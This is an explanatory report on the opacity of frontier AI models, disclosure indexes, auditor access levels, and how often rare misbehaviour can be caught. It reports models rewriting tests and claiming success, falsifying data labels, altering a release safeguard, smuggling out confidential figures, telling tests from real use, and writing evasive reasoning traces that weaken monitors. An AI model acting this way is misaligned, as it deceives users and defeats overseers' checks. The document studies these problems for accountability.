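# The opacity of frontier AI models and the case for transparency and shared safety research

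## What is hidden when a frontier AI model is closed?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write software, summarise a contract and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI programs each did a single job. A few companies, known as developers or labs, train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. The leading American developers mostly sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the models themselves in-house.

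A model's behavior depends on its weights. A model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, examine it and alter it.

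### Open and closed weights

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests to the developer's service and receive the model's output. Researchers call this black-box access when a person can do nothing else. Deeper access is anything beyond that, such as a view of the network's internal activity as it works, the ability to train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), the weights themselves, or the records of how the developer trained it.

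An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model can later become open-weight. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service in July 2026, and within three days it had to turn away new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. According to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), the company planned to publish the weights a week later so that other organisations could host and modify the model. In *Beyond the binary* (2025), the think tank CFG stressed that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

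A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about how it was built. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which reports yearly scores for developers' disclosures, names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as companies that publish weights but say little about their practices. One exception is a public consortium in Switzerland that released a national model's weights, data and training code together.

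In early December 2026, the strongest model on public sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding the day a closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which published *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at four months in May, and at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October.

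The gap also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its ranking in October to rely mostly on private questions or withheld answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Against models whose weights were already out, the gap was 26 points. Public test questions can leak into training data and inflate scores, which would explain some of the change. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests at the same time, so secrecy may not account for all of it.

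These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, but that model is months behind the best closed models and even further behind the developers' internal systems.

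### From training data to release

An invented case can show what exists at each stage of a closed model's life. A programmer gives a model a faulty program and a set of automatic tests, and asks it to fix the program until the tests pass. The model instead rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes, then reports that the repair is complete. This is misbehaviour, which is conduct by a model that its developer or user did not intend, such as cheating, deceiving or exceeding instructions. If the programmer had installed the faulty program in a hospital, the event would be an incident, which is a specific occasion when misbehaviour caused harm or could have.

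Developers and the workers they hire build a training dataset by gathering text, images and code from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. Outsiders usually see neither the dataset nor the decisions about what to leave out. Both matter because the choice of data shapes a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work.

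Pretraining comes next. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, typically predicting the next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet suitable for customers, who ordinarily never get to use it.

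Developers then refine the base model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a great many tasks and is rewarded for the outputs it should produce more often. For conversation, the reward follows human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check. The habit of rewriting tests could easily start here, since a check based only on whether the tests pass will reward a tampered test as much as a real fix. The developer holds the tasks, the reward rules, successive versions of the model and the model's attempts, including those that cheated. It also holds the reasoning traces, or chains of thought, which are the text that the model writes while working towards an answer. In the invented case, a trace might contain a line about changing the tests, which would give an early warning to an engineer who read it. A customer commonly sees only a summary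 of the trace, if anything.

Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on models that do privileged work, such as writing research code, generating training data and evaluating other models. They cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's that its researchers used Codex, a coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of Codex itself. These statements are too general for outsiders to work out how long the models run without a person steering them, or how many of their changes to the training code a human expert reviews. A model that tampers with tests would do more damage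 inside the developer than at a customer's company. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with unintended goals could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

At release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or run programs. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little supervision, is called an agent. The public gets black-box access to this combined system, not to the model alone. The developer usually also publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Some developers also publish a risk report, in which they argue how large the danger from their models is and why. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the developer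 tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The developer chooses what to include in all three kinds of document.

Once customers start using a model, its developer accumulates logs of what they ask and what the model does. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on legal disputes over AI, treats these logs as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice. It also lists internal documentation, expertise and the software tools needed for analysis among the things that companies have and their opponents lack. A researcher with access to the model but not the logs could get it to rewrite tests in a laboratory and still not know whether this happens to one customer in fifty or one in a million.

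### Withheld facts and unknown facts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two problems that are both called opacity. The first is an "information asymmetry", in which the developer knows something and has not told anyone. For example, the developer knows whether its engineers saw the model tampering with tests during training, how often they saw it, and what they changed in response, and it could publish this information immediately.

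The second is a gap in scientific understanding. Why does the model tamper with one set of tests and leave another alone? Will it do so in a situation that nobody has tried? The developer may have every weight and every log and still be unable to answer. A network spreads its information across enormous numbers of units, so researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. The methods that try to do so, known as interpretability, depend on heavy simplifications and can mislead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and added that they are right to be concerned. (Writers also use "black box" for this condition, which invites confusion. A model can be a black box in this sense to people who have complete access to it.)

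Disclosure can reveal only what a developer already knows. A developer might publish everything it knows about a model, in good faith, and still be wrong about what the model will do next. Tests before release do not reliably predict behavior afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A confident claim in a risk report may therefore rest on a measurement the company is withholding or on a guess that nobody can yet check, and the reader needs to know which.

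Secrecy slows work on what nobody understands about these models, because it keeps independent scientists away from the systems they would need to study. Some other facts are unknown only because the developer has never run an experiment that would take an afternoon. Only a duty to run such tests would reveal these facts, since a duty to publish existing results would not cover them.

### Who could use the information

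The value of a disclosure depends on who receives it. The public includes customers, journalists and most academic researchers. A plain notice that a model sometimes rewrites tests would be enough to make programmers check its work, even without access to the weights. Published statements also create a record, and Charnock and colleagues point out that others can later compare a company's claims and conduct with it.

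Governments can act on information in ways the public cannot, by setting rules, investigating or preparing for a danger. The facts useful to them are often about scale and direction, such as whether a developer is moving a growing share of its computing power from customers to internal use, which may indicate how fast it is automating its own research. Governments can use such information even if it is not public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, recommends that developers write a system card before using a model internally, and show it at least to the staff who will use the model and to selected government bodies.

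Outside evaluators are independent or governmental organisations that assess a developer's models or practices. They have the skill to find what the developer missed, but they need deeper access to do so. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, which no one could have found by reading a system card. An evaluator who works inside the company with access like an employee's is called an embedded evaluator. In return for access, evaluators often accept redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication at the developer's request.

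Rival developers are best placed to use a safety finding, since they can look for the same fault in their own models and copy the remedy. But they can also use a careless disclosure to copy a research method, and news that one company has shifted computing power towards automated research may push the others to hurry. They can get some of what they want without any disclosure by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To limit the risks of disclosure, Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to everyone and sensitive detail only to regulators and trusted third parties, through secure channels. This protects trade secrets reasonably well, but the public has to rely on the judgement of those who see the sensitive detail.

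### How secrecy grew

Early in 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. It called this decision an experiment and cited its Charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would become more important.

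OpenAI then released the model in stages. It published successively larger versions, shared the biggest ones with selected partners, and looked for harm between releases. After nine months it released the full weights and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's later flagship models stayed closed, and CFG wrote in 2025 that the company had opened none of its models since GPT-2. OpenAI remained open about its methods somewhat longer, publishing a large research paper with GPT-3. That changed in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, in which OpenAI discussed the model's capabilities, limitations and safety but withheld its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The company cited safety, as it had in the GPT-2 announcement, but also "the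 competitive landscape", which it had not mentioned then. It said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Withholding information about a model also hinders outside researchers more than it used to. In 2019 OpenAI assumed that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and saw its caution mainly as a way to gain time for discussion. Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so independent scientists cannot rebuild one to see how it was made. They depend on what the developer publishes, and that has become harder to piece together. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reports that the information on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series is scattered across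 system cards, launch posts and model pages.

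## How much do AI developers disclose, and does scoring them change it?

Because this information is scattered, few readers can tell whether one developer discloses more than another. Three projects gather and assess it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts the facts a company makes public. The AI Safety Index grades a company's safety practices, and a yearly report from Partnership on AI tracks what companies publish about the effects of their models after release.

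### One hundred questions for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, which includes the general-purpose models described above and image generators such as Midjourney's. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, human labour, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the developer enforces its rules and whether it discloses incidents.

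A company earns a point for each indicator it answers in enough detail. For example, one indicator requires a company to disclose its five largest sources of licensed training data. All points count equally, so a company gains as much by publishing its terms of use as by publishing the results of its risk tests.

The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The team wrote the reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It searched public sources by hand and then used an AI agent to find what it had missed. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreeing 89.4% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and could reply, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

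The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, scored between 26 and 46.

IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so it probably gives away less of value when it explains its methods. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

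On some subjects, almost no company disclosed anything. None disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure the model's abilities, so readers cannot check whether leaked questions inflated its scores. None published what outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safeguards, or gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed what their models cost and how much computing power the final training run took. Ten of the 13 companies gave no key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

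Companies disclose more about their models' abilities than about the risks. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Three companies disclosed how well their safeguards worked. Every company published its terms of use, which also help it defend itself in court.

The five developers whose flagship models have open weights averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed weights. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open group's average, and Writer raises the closed group's by a smaller amount. Without these three companies, the open group consists of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and both groups average 30. IBM is the only one of the 13 developers to release code that others can use to train and run its model.

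### The fall from 58 to 40

In 2024 the average score was 58. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of that year "has deteriorated", but the 2024 and 2025 averages are hard to compare. Stanford University (2025) cautioned in its announcement that this was the first edition to change the original indicators. Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged, 55 are new, and 36 rewrite, split or merge old ones. The team deliberately made some harder. A company could once earn a point by vaguely describing its model's abilities, but must now list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, since companies need to name only their top five data sources instead of all of them.

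The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged under 22 points, which pulled the overall average down. The nine companies scored in both years lost five or six points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. Changes at individual companies varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

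A change in who wrote the reports also complicates the comparison. All nine returning companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Company-written reports averaged 54 points in 2025, while those the team wrote averaged 25. Companies can reveal facts that outsiders can't find, but those that decline to take part may also be more secretive to begin with.

Cases where a company stopped disclosing a fact are better evidence of growing secrecy. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training dataset. Meta previously gave the type and number of chips it used, but now gives only the type and the total hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell sharply, partly because the earlier edition scored an open-weight model and the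 later one a closed model. Some important companies did become more secretive, but the drop in scores from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change across the industry.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a count. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains, and sent out a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

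The domains include risk assessment, whistleblowing and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Another domain, current harms, covers safety test results, lawsuits and military work, so the index partly measures conduct as well as disclosure. The table shows its grades beside the transparency scores. A dash means the index did not cover the company.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, summer 2026 (overall) | Safety Index, summer 2026 (information sharing) |
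|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) | B- |
| Amazon | 39 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- (0.87) | D |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) | D- |
| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) | D |
| Midjourney | 14 | – | – |
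| Z.ai | – | D- (0.88) | D |

The leading companies' results barely changed from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the survey. Six of the eight companies graded in both editions did worse on information sharing, while Google and Meta improved.

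Small changes in a developer's score are weak evidence that its practices have changed. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), 1.02 that winter and 0.47 the following summer, and it still has not published a safety framework. The institute changed its indicators between the first two of these editions, which may explain the rise better than anything DeepSeek did.

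In their written comments, which are more informative than the grades, the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the weakened promises as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

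Both indexes rank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other frontier developers they cover, but they measure different kinds of openness. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing, yet it earned at most 3 of the 34 transparency points for what went into Claude 4, as did OpenAI for o3. The information-sharing domain covers system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), published descriptions of intended behaviour, incident reporting and a company's stance on legislation, but not training data or computing power. Companies also get credit in that domain for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, although endorsing the call discloses nothing about a model.

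DeepSeek, by contrast, has published a fair amount about how it built its R1 model but very little about safety. IBM has no safety grade because the institute focuses on companies with the most capable models.

### What companies publish about effects

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what happens once people use a model. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies helped to found. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 providers, including Microsoft and Cohere but not xAI. Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that they divided four practices into 19 activities. The practices are sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

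The report's summary rates progress by groups of companies instead of ranking them. The leading companies made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on everything else. The rest made only limited progress on reporting incidents. (For their progress on usage, the summary gives "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.)

This sounds more positive than the Transparency Index, where companies earned only 25% of the available points for usage data. Both findings can be true, because Partnership on AI measured change over the past year, while Wan and colleagues measured how much companies had disclosed by 2025. Wan and colleagues, too, had praised Anthropic for publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations and another of the work people do with Claude.

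Partnership on AI found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Companies that voluntarily report security incidents often overlook broader harms to users. Laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private recipients, which may help a regulator but leaves these gaps in public knowledge.

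### High marks and hidden misbehaviour

All three projects depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them.

A company can therefore score well while revealing little about misbehaviour. IBM's disclosure on risk testing consists of scores in seven categories, such as violence, discrimination and deception. Its deception score is 0.87, where higher is better. That score doesn't show what the model did in any particular case, or whether it would deceive someone while working as an agent. None of the 100 transparency indicators specifically requires a developer to report misbehaviour that its staff saw during training or internal deployment.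 If engineers saw a model rewrite the tests it was supposed to pass, as in the invented case above, their company could leave this out without losing points.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on standard tests of ability, but results on tests of responsible behaviour remain sparse.

Another approach is to score models' behaviour directly, as the security company Gray Swan does for AI agents with a tracker launched in December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it showed large differences between models, with open-weight ones faring worst. The tracker's results on cheating do not follow the disclosure rankings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, although Anthropic leads OpenAI in both indexes. Google's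 Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, although Google has the joint second-best grade for information sharing. The comparison is loose because the indexes assess companies and the tracker assesses single models, but it gives no reason to treat a good disclosure score as a sign of a well-behaved model.

### Does scoring change anything?

The strongest evidence that scoring developers increases disclosure comes from 2024. For the first edition of the Transparency Index, in 2023, the team searched for public information itself, and the average score was 37 out of 100. Six months later, it asked 14 developers to submit reports on the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025) found that the average had risen to 58 and that each developer had released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several companies also set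 up internal procedures for answering.

Much of that rise came from asking companies directly for information they already had. The request, backed by a public score, was enough to get them to disclose some of it. A few of the disclosures were modest, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour to create training data.

The effect on participation did not last. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

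Customer demand may explain those three better than the index does. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about data and safeguards, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports from interviews that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. The Transparency Index includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

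The index still leads companies to disclose some facts. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights from theft, whereas an earlier study found that 11 of 16 had published nothing on the subject. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to new disclosures made for the index.

The Future of Life Institute also set out to improve companies' incentives, but its results are harder to interpret. It gave Anthropic an overall score of 2.64 in summer 2025, 2.67 that winter and 2.66 the following summer. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 over the same period. But Google DeepMind and Meta updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the scores caused.

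Research on restaurants shows how easily a grade can be credited with an improvement it did not cause. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants displayed to customers. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had then fallen by 20%, and the case became a standard argument for public grading. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two co-authors re-examined it with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness there would have declined anyway. Ho's team found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. Ho now sits on the Transparency Index's advisory board.

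The restaurant grades had two advantages over the AI indexes. Inspectors had been inside the kitchens, and researchers could measure harm using hospital records, which did not depend on what restaurants said about themselves. If the health benefit disappears even under those conditions, there is little reason to assume that voluntary disclosure scores make AI models safer. The closest AI equivalent to hospital records is the AI Incident Database, which logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. But that count also grows as more people use AI and more journalists write about it. Repeated tests of how models behave would be a better measure, because researchers could check whether a company's models behave better after its disclosures improve.

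## What can outsiders learn by testing a model through its public interface?

Anyone with an account can give a closed-weight model thousands of tasks, record what it does and count how often it cheats, and the developer does not control which results they publish. This method works well for common misbehaviour but badly for rare misbehaviour, and outsiders cannot use it on models that developers have not released.

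### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn depends on what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into categories that later work has largely kept. Beyond black-box access, "grey-box" access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. "White-box" access gives testers the whole network, including its weights, and allows fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and uses the model.

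The table applies these ideas to the hypothetical model from earlier, which rewrites the tests its code is supposed to pass. Raw reasoning traces and usage logs have separate rows because both are directly relevant to misbehaviour.

| Access | What the tester gets | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies and actions of the released system | Does the model rewrite tests on the tasks tried, and how often? |
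| Raw reasoning traces | The full text the model writes while working | Did it plan to cheat or misread the task? Did it suspect a test? |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities, some internal activity | How close did it come to cheating in runs where it behaved? |
| White-box | Weights, all internal activity, fine-tuning | What happens inside the network when it cheats? Does it have habits that later training only suppressed? |
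| Training records | Data, reward rules, internal test results | Did training reward the habit? Did staff see it, and what did they change? |
| Usage logs | Records of real requests and actions | How often does it happen to customers? |

One kind of access does not replace another. For example, an outsider with the weights could study the network for a year without learning whether the developer's engineers had already seen the model rewrite tests.

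Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for an audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Because they see only the combined system, they can't tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if the developer's own staff use the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, testers can search for failures more efficiently and use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities. The developer can allow this without giving them a copy of the weights by letting them run analyses on its computers.

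*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit and lists its advantages. The results come directly from the system people use, the method works however the developer built that system, and it carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The disagreement over black-box testing is partly about what the tester wants to know. The tests measure the finished product, filters included, which is what a customer cares about, but someone worried about internal deployment needs to know about the model without the filters.

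Most third-party evaluations still use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators also need information and time. Their lowest access level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information, and their highest, AL3, combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The time evaluators get can range from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Members of the public fall below AL1 because they get no access before release.

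### One run in 10,000

Suppose the model rewrites tests in one run out of every 10,000, at random. The chance that a single run is clean is 0.9999, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 1,000 runs this comes to about 90.5%. A researcher who runs 1,000 tests therefore has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the problem even once. For a 95% chance, the researcher needs

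*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 runs.

Suppose a model rewrites tests about once in every 10,000 uses. If customers use it 100 million times a day, it will rewrite tests about 10,000 times a day, but most researchers who try it 1,000 times will report finding nothing.

If a problem never appears in *n* runs, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in *n*. A problem that never appears in 1,000 runs could still occur at a rate of 3 in 1,000, which is 300,000 cases a day for a model that handles 100 million queries a day. Measuring a rate takes more runs than detecting a problem. A researcher who saw three cases in 30,000 runs could only place the true rate between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 3,400.

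According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research tested Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 tests in which the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do. Astra falsified none, which puts the rate under those instructions below about 1.5 in 10,000. OpenAI had given Apollo high-throughput access for these tests. Ordinary customers pay for each run and face limits on how many they can make, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits can keep results from reaching statistical significance.

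The arithmetic assumes that every run is equally risky, but real misbehaviour is more common in some situations than in others. If 1% of customers' tasks contain a faulty test and the model cheats on 1% of those, the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A researcher who knows to use faulty tests needs only about 300 runs for a 95% chance of catching the model cheating, while one who never tries a faulty test could run a million and find nothing. Knowing where to look can reduce the number of runs needed a hundredfold, and the developer's training records are the best guide to that.

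### What the developer's logs add

The developer has the volume and context that a public tester lacks. If it checked 1% of those 100 million daily uses, its sample would include about 100 genuine cases a day, along with the request that led to each one. Staff would still have to separate these cases from false alarms, and an automatic monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 of those a day.

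OpenAI used its records in a similar way before it released Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks from internal use, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one flagged case, Astra altered a software release safeguard to finish an urgent job.

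Outsiders could not have built this test, because the tasks came from private work. They would also struggle to match its realism. When OpenAI showed a model a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was real, the model chose wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the replay covers only one turn of each task, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from what customers do.

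Users' complaints are the nearest public substitute for logs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts and labelled by an AI classifier. The classifier rated 121 of them severe, and 45 involve tampering with tests. Researchers can use these reports to decide what to test for, but nobody has verified the events, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many runs went well. The reports also leave out cases that users didn't notice.

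### Reasoning traces, shown and hidden

A researcher who catches a model rewriting a test may not know whether it meant to cheat or misunderstood the task. The reasoning trace can often settle this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models from four developers multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scores the work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of cheating episodes the trace contained an explicit rationale for the shortcut.

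Customers rarely see a model's full reasoning trace, partly because rivals could use it for distillation. Even invited evaluators may not see it. Apollo measured how often Astra's traces mentioned that the model might be in a test, but it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

Full traces may also be getting less informative. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor watching it work, usually a second AI model, can tell when it misbehaves. OpenAI reported that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. In OpenAI's tests, the model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer. The score reflects both the share of cases the monitor catches when the behavior occurred and the share it clears when the behavior didn't occur.

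When the monitor could read only the trace, Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra's traces are shorter, sometimes empty or nearly empty, and often leave out the evidence. Most of the gap closes when Astra writes longer traces. It persists in two sets of tests where something planted in the task shifted Astra's answers, but the traces justified those answers with reasons that seemed unrelated to it. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though the reasons weren't always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

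Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its traces. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI asked Astra not to think about a trivia question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug in its trace and still answered correctly.

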